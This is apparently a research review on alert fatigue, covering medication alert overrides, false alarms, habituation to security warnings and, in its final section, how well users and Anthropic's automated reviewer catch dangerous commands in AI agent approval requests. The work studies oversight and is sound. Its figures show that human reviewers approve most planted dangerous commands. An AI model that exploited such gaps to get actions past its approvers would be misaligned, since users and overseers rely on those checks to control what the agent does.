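Doctors were most often right when they overrode allergy alerts, partly because allergy records are poor. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, examined 342,338 allergy alerts for opioid painkillers at two Boston hospitals. In 38.2% of cases, the recorded reaction didn't involve the immune system. An upset stomach, for example, is a common side effect of opioids, but if somebody records it as an allergy, the software will warn about it every time a doctor prescribes the drug.

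The 0% for interactions comes from a study with only 15 overridden interaction alerts, according to Villa Zapata and colleagues. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* is more informative because it focused on the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates, reviewing eight overrides from each. Even in this group, 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. Of the 158 inappropriate ones, 28.5% risked a sharp fall in blood pressure, 21.5% risked serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger) and 16.5% risked harm to the heart.

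Overrides of kidney alerts are less often appropriate, at least in some places. These alerts warn that a patient's kidneys may clear a drug too slowly. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged only 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) appropriate. Most of those 85 involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in kidney function around the drug's threshold. Becker's reports that only 2.2% of kidney-related overrides at the teaching hospital mentioned earlier were appropriate, far below the range in the table.

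Differences in the alerts themselves can change these figures. The 2020 review includes two intensive care studies from one Boston hospital, conducted before and after it replaced its in-house software with a commercial system. Doctors overrode 74.4% of kidney alerts in the first study and 97.1% in the second, while the share of overrides that were appropriate rose from 27% to 87.5%. The override rate probably rose because the new system raised more alerts that deserved to be overridden, not because doctors became more careless.

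Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, found that prescribers overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. For the highest-severity interactions, prescribers overrode 87% of the alerts, and only 0.5% of those overrides were appropriate.

### One override rate, two different wards

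Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 alerts and override 900. On the safe ward, 95% of the overrides are appropriate, compared with 40% on the dangerous ward. For simplicity, assume both wards were right to change the other 100 orders.

| | Safe ward | Dangerous ward |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 900 | 900 |
| Appropriate overrides | 855 | 360 |
| Inappropriate overrides | 45 | 540 |
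| Orders that needed changing | 145 | 640 |
| Share of those that the ward changed | 69% | 16% |

Clinicians on both wards override 90% of alerts. But those on the dangerous ward let through 12 times as many orders that they should have changed, and their catch rate is less than a quarter of the safe ward's.

A low override rate can mislead in the same way. The Taipei doctors overrode only 387 of every 1,000 alerts. If the reviewers judged those overrides correctly, about 378 of them were inappropriate, more than eight times as many per 1,000 alerts as on the safe ward.

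### What happens to patients after an override

An inappropriate override doesn't necessarily injure anyone. Only five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a medicine. All five found more of these events after inappropriate overrides.

Edrees and colleagues found 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides. Villa Zapata and colleagues quote adverse drug event rates of 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones. The rate was roughly twice as high after inappropriate overrides, but more than 90% of them had no injury recorded afterward. Patients were sometimes injured after appropriate overrides too, because a doctor may reasonably accept a drug's risk when the alternative is worse.

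The evidence is limited. Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, started from more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care but identified seven adverse drug events in the sample they reviewed. These events were more likely after inappropriate overrides, but seven are too few for a precise estimate. All of these comparisons are also observational, and very ill patients may both need riskier prescriptions and suffer more complications, whatever the doctor does about the alert.

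Making alerts very hard to override is also risky. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, others had their warfarin stopped by mistake, and the researchers ended the trial early.

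### Do the alerts help patients?

Even if prescribers override most alerts, the ones they accept could prevent enough harm to justify the alerts overall. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review of research published since 2015, found moderate evidence that computerised ordering with medication alerts reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents adverse drug events.

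Much of this research can't isolate the effect of the alerts. Many studies compared a computer system with paper, and legible, standardised orders would prevent some errors even without alerts. Most also lacked a control group. One review that AHRQ summarises looked specifically at interruptive alerts. In that review, 53% of the evaluations found a significant benefit, mostly in what doctors prescribed, while 34% found no significant effect and 6% found a harmful one. Only two studies measured patient outcomes, and neither found an improvement.

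Weaker study designs also tend to give more favourable results. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, alerts improved prescribing in 50 of 56 non-randomised studies but only eight of 13 randomised trials. Results also varied by alert type. Drug allergy alerts helped in all four studies where the reviewers could isolate their effect, and drug interaction alerts helped in five of ten.

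Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, limited their review to randomised trials and prospective studies with a control group, and found eight, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27), but didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34). The second interval includes both a substantial benefit and a moderate harm, so the studies provide little evidence for a warning that prescribers see every day, but they don't show that it is useless.

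AHRQ adds that studies of the alerts' benefits rarely measure overrides or fatigue, and vice versa, so it couldn't determine whether the alerts do more good than harm.

### Bad alerts or tired prescribers?

One view is that a high override rate mainly shows that the alerts are bad, because many of them tell doctors nothing new. The Japanese password study cites earlier research in which physicians overrode 91.5% of interaction alerts but already knew about 82% of the interactions. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of alerts for very severe interactions. When pharmacists reviewed overridden alerts, they made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. The study notes that some of these alerts may still have worked, because a doctor can override the warning and then order a heart trace or stop one of the drugs before the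 pharmacist looks. The override rate is therefore an even worse measure of whether doctors paid attention.

The strongest evidence for this view is that doctors respond very differently to different kinds of alerts. In the later of the two Boston intensive care studies, they overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. If repeated warnings had simply worn these doctors out, we would expect them to have dismissed both kinds.

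The other view is that prescribers have seen so many alerts that they no longer judge each one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the true ones. The outpatient kidney study fits this view. Prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest averaged 70%. But prescribers with many kidney alerts may also treat more patients with stable kidney disease, whose renewals each trigger the same warning, so the higher override rate could reflect familiarity with the patient as easily as fatigue.

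Bad alerts are a weaker explanation for the figures from Edrees and colleagues. Reviewers thought clinicians should have responded differently to nearly all the overridden warnings about the most severe drug interactions. Fatigue could be the cause, but so could a badly worded alert window or a doctor who underestimates the risk.

The two views are compatible, since prescribers may learn from needless alerts to ignore the important ones. I expect that most overrides result from poor alerts and a smaller, more dangerous group results from lost attention, but an overall override rate doesn't distinguish between them.

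Overrides vary by type of alert in a way that a general loss of attention wouldn't produce, since fatigue should affect all types about equally. Ray and colleagues make this point using an outpatient study, and the 2020 review gives its figures. Prescribers in the study overrode 85% of suggestions to switch to a drug on the approved list, and 57% of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode 60% of interaction alerts, but only 12% of those overrides were appropriate.

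To apply the sustained-decline test that Ray and colleagues propose, a hospital would have to sample alerts regularly and have experts judge each response, including when clinicians accepted the alert. If 80% of responses were appropriate in the first months of a new system, and the share later fell to 60% and stayed there, that would suggest fatigue, provided the mix of alerts, patients and workload hadn't changed much. The Boston opioid study followed overrides for ten years and found that the rate rose to 89.7%, but this would meet the test only if the overrides also became less appropriate.

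Even then, something else might explain the decline, so one earlier review, which Ray and colleagues discuss, proposed pairing the rate of inappropriate overrides with a separate measure of mental workload or desensitisation. Most reviews don't do this. The most common measure, reported by 12 of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, was the number of alerts that fired, which doesn't show whether a prescriber read them.

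## Why do people stop heeding repeated warnings?

People may dismiss a warning because they have learned that most warnings like it are false. They may also have seen it so often that they no longer notice it, have too much else to deal with, or meet real danger so rarely that they no longer expect it. All of these can look like fatigue, but each explanation predicts that people will start paying attention again under different conditions, so each calls for a different remedy.

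### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector checks for an event that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. Its sensitivity is 99%, so it raises an alarm for 99% of real events. Its specificity is 95%, so it stays silent in 95% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 100,000 checks, we would expect:

- 100 real events, of which the detector catches 99 and misses one
- 99,900 checks with no event, of which 5%, or 4,995, produce a false alarm
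- 5,094 alarms in total (99 + 4,995).

The share that are true, the positive predictive value (PPV), is 99 ÷ 5,094, or about 1.9%. The same steps give a general formula, where p is the share of checks in which the event is present:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Most alarms are false because the event is absent in 999 of every 1,000 checks. Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only to 2.0%, while raising specificity to 99% would bring it to 9%, and 99.9% would bring it to about 50%. The original detector would also reach a PPV of 69% if the event were present in 1 of every 10 checks. A high share of false alarms, like the one Drew and colleagues found in San Francisco, therefore doesn't prove on its own that a monitor is badly made.

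Designers usually set the alarm threshold very low, even though a higher one would prevent many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, which aims to miss as few critical events as possible. In the example, the detector misses one event in 94,906 silent checks, so people can rely almost completely on its silence, even though they can hardly rely on its alarms at all.

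### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many false ones. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured it by interrupting 138 students with alarms during a demanding task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

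Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms produces more errors than always making the more likely choice, though it may feel like a sensible compromise. Suppose 30% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, while someone who answers a random 30% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

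Group averages can exaggerate how many people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) asked students to run a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers as faulty, and the students decided whether to send each container back while also doing mental arithmetic. They earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one. In every condition, the detector caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only the share of containers that were faulty, from roughly 5% to roughly 82%, which raised the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%.

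In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. On average, they seemed to answer alarms at about the rate that alarms were true. When 10% of alarms were true, for example, they answered about 16% in the second half of the session. But most individuals had settled on answering either nearly all alarms or almost none. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

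Manzey and colleagues then let another 80 students check an alarm by opening an image of the container, which took about eight seconds and interrupted their arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, the students checked most of them, and nobody ignored 90% or more. They made the right decision on 98% of these alarms. When 90% of alarms were true, they made the right decision on 87%, because they often trusted the alarm without checking.

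In a third experiment, checking took longer, about 14 seconds, and the students still checked most alarms unless nearly all were true. In a fourth, a heavier workload from other tasks did affect the result. Checking also slowed the students' other work. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, students who could check them completed about 61 arithmetic orders per block, compared with 75 for those who couldn't.

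These students worked in blocks of about 13 minutes, so the experiments can't show whether people would keep checking for years. They do show that a low PPV isn't enough to make people ignore alarms. Their response also depends heavily on whether they can easily find out which alarms are true and have time to do so.

Evidence from driving is less consistent. In one experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often with systems that had very different false-alarm rates.

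### Missing what is rare

Bliss and Manzey studied people who respond to a detector. In other jobs, people look for the targets themselves, as when a security officer examines X-rays of bags. In this kind of visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues are known for their work on this low-prevalence effect.

In signal detection theory, a person can start missing more dangers for two reasons. Their discrimination, written d′, may have worsened, so they are less able to tell dangerous items from harmless ones. Or their criterion may have risen, so an item must look more suspicious before they act on it.

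Suppose an officer forms an impression of how suspicious each bag looks. Harmless bags score 0 on average and dangerous bags score 2, and both kinds vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that produces the fewest errors is

d′ ÷ 2 + ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where d′ is 2 and p is the share of bags that are dangerous. If half the bags are dangerous, the best threshold is 1. The officer then catches 84% of dangerous bags and needlessly stops 16% of harmless ones. If 2 bags in 100 are dangerous, the best threshold rises to about 2.9. The officer now stops fewer than 1 in 500 harmless bags but catches only 17% of the dangerous ones.

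The officer sees equally well in both cases and isn't tired in either. The catch rate drops sharply because the rule treats a missed weapon and a needless search as equally bad. If a missed weapon were 49 times as bad, the best threshold would go back to 1 even with 2 dangerous bags in 100.

*Not All Rules Are Equal* reports this kind of shift in a laboratory experiment. Participants pressed a button when they heard an unusual sound. After one unusual sound, they were more reluctant to press again when a second was unlikely (a criterion of 0.13) than when it was likely (−0.30). A higher criterion means more reluctance. Poorer hearing can't explain the difference, because participants were slightly better at telling unusual sounds from ordinary ones when a repeat was unlikely (a d′ of 3.9 against 3.5).

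How well people tell targets from non-targets also matters, and this ability varies from person to person. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that people who searched well when targets were common were also more accurate when targets were rare. These people raised fewer false alarms (a correlation of −0.32), which suggests that they were better at recognizing targets, not just more willing to report them. The same study describes the existing experimental remedy for the low-prevalence effect as imperfect because false alarms rose along with hits.

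An approval request interrupts the user like an alarm, but it appears before harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, so the user still has to work out which are dangerous.

### Habituation to a familiar warning

Habituation can occur without any belief about whether warnings are true. In the theory that most of the security research relies on, the brain builds a model of something it has seen and compares the next sighting with that model. The response weakens when the two match and recovers when they don't. The theory predicts that attention will return after a break, when the model has faded, or when the warning looks different. But someone who has learned that an alarm is usually false has no reason to trust it more because it has turned red.

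Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell sharply as people saw the same images again, and that it fell more for security warnings than for images of ordinary software. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a later study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a large drop after only the second exposure. Participants habituated much less to polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

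Those studies couldn't show what happens over several days. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day they saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with images of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest gained a symbol, a red background or an animation.

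Participants rested their eyes on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day, but only 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight by about 0.37 points per image, which was not enough to make up for the decline. By the fifth day, the scans no longer showed a significant recovery. The changing warnings held attention better, although they didn't improve the overnight recovery. The researchers also showed new software images each day as a baseline for ordinary tiredness.

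*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment. It argues that habituation is an automatic response of the brain, not wilful carelessness, and the scans fit that view. But people need fewer glances to recognise a familiar picture, so looking less isn't necessarily a mistake. The participants also had nothing to lose by ignoring a warning in the scanner.

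Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and had quizzed them on this list.

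The students saw only about five of these warnings a day. Even so, among those who always saw the same design, the share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% at the start to 55% at the end. Among students whose warning design kept changing, it fell from 87% to 76%. The odds of rejecting a risky app roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, although this estimate is imprecise.

The rarity of forbidden permissions is a poor explanation for this decline, because about 37% of the warnings listed one. Forgetting the list is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups, since both had the same time to forget it. Students may have learned that ignoring the warnings did no harm, because none lost photos or money after installing a risky app. But a new background doesn't make a warning more accurate, which suggests that habituation accounts for at least part of the gap. The animations may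 also have slowed some students down before they could tap.

An experiment on birds comes closer to separating the effect of repeated alarms from the effect of false ones. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm calls in Western Australian magpies*, researchers played eight alarm calls to each bird. With no snake present, the birds spent 59% of their time vigilant after the first call and 9% after the eighth. With a snake present, they spent 72% of their time vigilant after the first call and 56% after the eighth. The number of calls was the same, so repetition alone didn't cause the drop to 9%. However, the sight of the snake may have kept the birds alert regardless of the calls.

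### Ignoring a warning on first sight

If the brain compares each warning with what it has seen before, people may ignore a new warning because it resembles something trivial. Psychologists call this generalisation. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested it in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) with 600 online workers who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, the workers had to click "continue" on a small box showing their score. Some workers saw a security warning, apparently from an outside website, in place of the score box after the first picture. Others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

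One warning, a request for permission to see the user's location, looked very much like the score box. About 25% of workers accepted it when it came first, compared with about 46% when it came fifteenth. Acceptance of a request to install a browser extension, which looked fairly similar to the score box, rose from about 25% to 39%, a borderline statistically significant result. Acceptance did not change significantly for two warnings that looked quite different from the score box.

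To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed some workers a picture of a yellow duck in place of the warning. Workers took about as long to respond to the duck when it appeared fifteenth as when it appeared first, so they hadn't just become quicker at dismissing everything. But the four warnings differed in content as well as appearance, and each group had only about 60 people. The workers were also under time pressure and may have become more absorbed in the task.

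A newer paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three further experiments, two of them in the field. They show that habituation carries over less when a warning looks different from ordinary notifications or requires a different kind of interaction. The paper adds that habituation may carry over even if people can consciously tell the two apart. Training people to tell them apart is therefore a doubtful solution.

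### Overload or desensitisation?

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two competing explanations for alert fatigue in prescribing software. The overload explanation is that clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The desensitisation explanation is that each alert works best when it is new and gradually loses its effect. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts for vaccines or diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

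The results mostly favoured overload, specifically from the reminders themselves. For each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These repeats made up about a quarter of all reminders. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference, so general busyness doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

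Clinicians may accept repeated reminders less often because they have already made the decision. If they rejected a reminder the first time, they rejected later copies 88% of the time. A doctor who has decided that a test is unsuitable for a patient needs little thought to reject the same reminder again. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts because nobody could review more than a million alerts by hand, and they couldn't tell which rejections were right.

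They found little sign of desensitisation. If it had occurred, acceptance of a new reminder should have peaked early and then declined. Only one new reminder, a prompt to give older patients a flu vaccine, did this, but by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

This is weaker evidence against habituation than it may seem. The test had enough data for only six new reminders and 46 clinicians. More importantly, these clinicians typically received over 4,000 reminders a year in the same software. If habituation spreads between warnings that look alike, they would have been habituated to a new reminder before they first saw it, and its acceptance rate would have had little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure may have hidden both effects.

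Clinicians also accepted so few drug alerts, fewer than 1%, that any further decline would be hard to detect. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept one, even after adjustment for patient complexity. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have had less training in pharmacology.

Earlier studies disagree. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. They also cite two in which the volume of alerts was unrelated to the share that clinicians overrode, which counts against overload. At most, their own results show that, for reminders in one group of clinics, quantity and repetition mattered more than how long a reminder had been in use.

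### Warnings in browsers and on phones

Software users clicked through warnings long before AI agents began asking for approval. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) summarise three well-known studies in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought if they resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown during installation. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that how well browser warnings work depends strongly on their design.

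Only some of these findings point to habituation. Böhme and Köpsell's result fits it well, and they suggested that the automatic response to licence agreements carries over to more important questions about safety and privacy. But the Android users may never have understood the permissions, and the differences between browser warnings, like those between types of medication alert, are hard to attribute to repetition alone.

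Akhawe and Felt also found that users were least likely to heed the most common error about a website's security certificate, and responded to it fastest. The researchers took this as a sign of fatigue, but it could equally be the cry-wolf effect. If the error is common because many harmless websites have badly configured certificates, users will have learned, correctly, that it rarely means an attack.

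Much of the older research has this ambiguity. Of 11 earlier studies that Vance, Jenkins and colleagues reviewed, seven inferred habituation from people's behaviour without measuring it. In one, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those who ignored it later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. People often don't know why they did something, so these explanations are weak evidence about the cause.

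Two of the other studies, by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, measured whether people noticed a change in a dialog's text after dismissing the dialog many times in quick succession. In the first, only 14% noticed immediately. In the second, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. A person who doesn't notice that the text has changed can't be weighing its contents, so the cry-wolf effect can't fully explain these failures. However, nobody sees that many dialogs so quickly in ordinary use.

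### Is it rational to ignore a poor warning?

Some of this behaviour is sensible. Answering an alarm is worthwhile if

PPV × (cost of a missed event) > (1 − PPV) × (cost of a needless response)

With a PPV of 1.9%, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if missing a real event is at least 50 times as bad as responding needlessly. Missing a cardiac arrest is easily that much worse than a short walk down a corridor, but missing a reminder about a routine blood test may not be. If each response takes a minute, staff would spend 85 hours answering the 5,094 alarms in the earlier example to find 99 real events, and some of that time would otherwise go to other patients.

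Clinicians sometimes give reasons other than fatigue for disregarding alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one said that an alert about resuscitation status appeared when they had opened the patient's chart for a different purpose, so dealing with it wasn't a priority. Another said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them and therefore felt no fatigue. The second clinician might override every alert and still pay attention to danger from other sources.

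Manzey and colleagues likewise point out that when their students couldn't check alarms and most were false, ignoring every alarm produced the most correct decisions and left more time for the other task. But they add that this was rational for the students' scores, not for safety. The scoring counted a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas in a hospital a missed emergency can harm a patient and a false alarm only makes a nurse walk to the bedside needlessly. A nurse's habit of ignoring alarms can therefore make their own workload easier to manage while putting patients on the ward at risk.

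The rational view also doesn't explain several findings. People who match probabilities make more errors than they need to. Students accepted apps with permissions they had been told to reject, and did so less often when the warning had a new background. Online workers accepted a security request more readily after dismissing a series of harmless score boxes, which had no bearing on whether the request was safe. A purely rational user would respond to a warning's content and reliability and ignore its resemblance to something else.

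The evidence suggests that people stop heeding warnings for several reasons. Nurses and prescribers probably ignore alarms largely because they have learned that most are false, since their responses vary so much with the type of alarm and the patient. Habituation has better experimental support for on-screen security warnings, which look alike and rarely have a visible consequence. The number of prompts per visit also seems to affect whether prescribers heed them.

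### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause | What would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most alarms are false | People respond more when more alarms are true, whatever the alarms look like | Reduce false alarms, or make each alarm quick to check |
| Danger is rare | People catch more when targets are more common, with no improvement in discrimination | Remove harmless cases before a person sees them, stress the cost of a miss, or add test cases |
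| Habituation | Attention returns after a break or a change in appearance | Show the warning less often and vary its design |
| Resemblance to trivial notices | People ignore a serious warning the first time they see it, but only if it looks familiar | Give serious warnings their own appearance and a different way to respond |
| Overload | Responses fall as more alerts appear at once | Limit the alerts per task and remove repeats |
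| Poor understanding | People misjudge the warning even when it is new and rare | Rewrite the warning |

Some of these remedies can work against each other. Raising an alarm's threshold increases the PPV, but more real events then trigger no alarm, and people who have learned to rely on the alarm won't be looking for them. Varying a warning's design can hold attention, but it won't help a user who reads the warning carefully and still can't tell whether the action is safe. Even with changing designs, the students in the field experiment were installing about a quarter of the risky apps after three weeks.

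Removing harmless prompts is the most appealing remedy because it addresses several causes at once. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the harmless bags in the luggage example and none of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous bags would rise from 2% to about 17%, the threshold that minimizes errors would fall from about 2.9 to 1.8, and the officer would catch about 58% of the dangerous bags instead of 17%. With far fewer bags to check, the officer would also have more time for each and fewer chances to habituate. But the gain depends on the filter's accuracy, because the officer will never see a dangerous bag that it removes by mistake.

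## Do approval requests from AI agents train users to rubber-stamp?

The idea that approval requests train users to rubber-stamp combines four claims: that users approve nearly everything, that they miss dangerous requests, that they get worse at reviewing as they see more requests, and that the requests cause this decline. Each could be true without the ones after it, and the evidence gets weaker from the first to the last.

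Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which can count approvals in Claude Code and commissioned the largest experiment. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found approval requests in 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. A single task, such as restructuring a program's login code, can produce dozens of requests, according to the same paper.

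### Users approve nearly everything

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, and by August the figure was 97%. Neither of its articles explains how it calculated the figure. The rate could have risen without users becoming less careful. Newer models may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Anthropic had also introduced auto mode, in which a separate model allows or blocks actions in place of the user. If the users who refused the most requests switched to auto mode, the approval rate among those still answering requests would have risen.

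Neither a high approval rate nor a low false-block rate shows whether anyone reads the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. One reviewer refuses all five, plus 25 harmless ones. Another approves all five and refuses 30 harmless ones. Both reviewers approve 97% of the requests, and their false-block rates are similar (2.5% and 3.0%).

A 97% approval rate would prove that users approve some dangerous requests only if more than 3% of requests were dangerous. If 10% were dangerous, for example, users who refused 3% of all requests could catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't estimate what share of requests is dangerous, but says most are probably for safe, routine commands.

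The company contrasts the 97% with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for approval, which they reject 39% of the time. But plans may deserve rejection far more often than commands do. A user can reject a safe plan because they wanted a different feature or a simpler design, whereas most commands carry out work the user has already asked for. The contrast would be better evidence of inattention if someone had checked how many of the plans and commands users should have refused.

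Surveys come closer to the question of whether people read what they approve. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about approval requests. The answers overlap:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully
- 33.6% said they skim them
- 31.8% said they check which file the request names
- 20.6% said they approve by default.

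*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers on how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

Both surveys rely on volunteers to describe their own habits, and inattentive people may not notice their own inattention. Respondents can also click through a survey without reading it. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them because respondents finished implausibly fast. Still, the surveys suggest that rubber-stamping is common but far from universal, and that it depends on what the agent asks to do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher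 privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested the second claim in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

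The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
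| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught almost nothing that the automated reviewer missed. Running a command only if both approved it would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the set-up represents ordinary use. The testers had no stake in the code and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so even a careful developer might have approved more in this test than at work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

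We also don't know how many testers could recognise the danger. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption that Willison (2026) reproduces calls them paid developers. Someone who rarely uses shell commands might read a destructive one carefully and still approve it. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't check how obvious the danger was.

Each tester saw only one planted request, so a refusal doesn't show whether that tester would catch most dangers or just got lucky. The study also doesn't report how often testers blocked safe requests. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of ordinary requests, so a few of the 143 testers might have refused the planted request for reasons unrelated to its danger.

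Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The vendor recorded the responses, which offers some protection against bias, but Anthropic commissioned the work and chose which details to publish.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI agent security, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. In that post, Willison criticizes the automated reviewer, which missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic's separate tests of attacks hidden in material the agent reads. Willison wants independent confirmation of those tests but doesn't dispute the 13.6%.

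### Other tests found much higher catch rates

Nobody appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment independently, but other tests have measured how well people spot a dangerous request. Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers review 12 requests each, half of which were malicious. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* describes a browser game that gives players one minute to approve or deny an agent's commands. Its *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that people have played the game more than 40,000 times and made over 409,000 decisions.

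| Test | Dangerous requests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers doing a coding task | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, volunteers shown an ordinary request | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants approving each action | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |
| scalex.dev, players looking for threats | Mixed with routine commands | About 67% |

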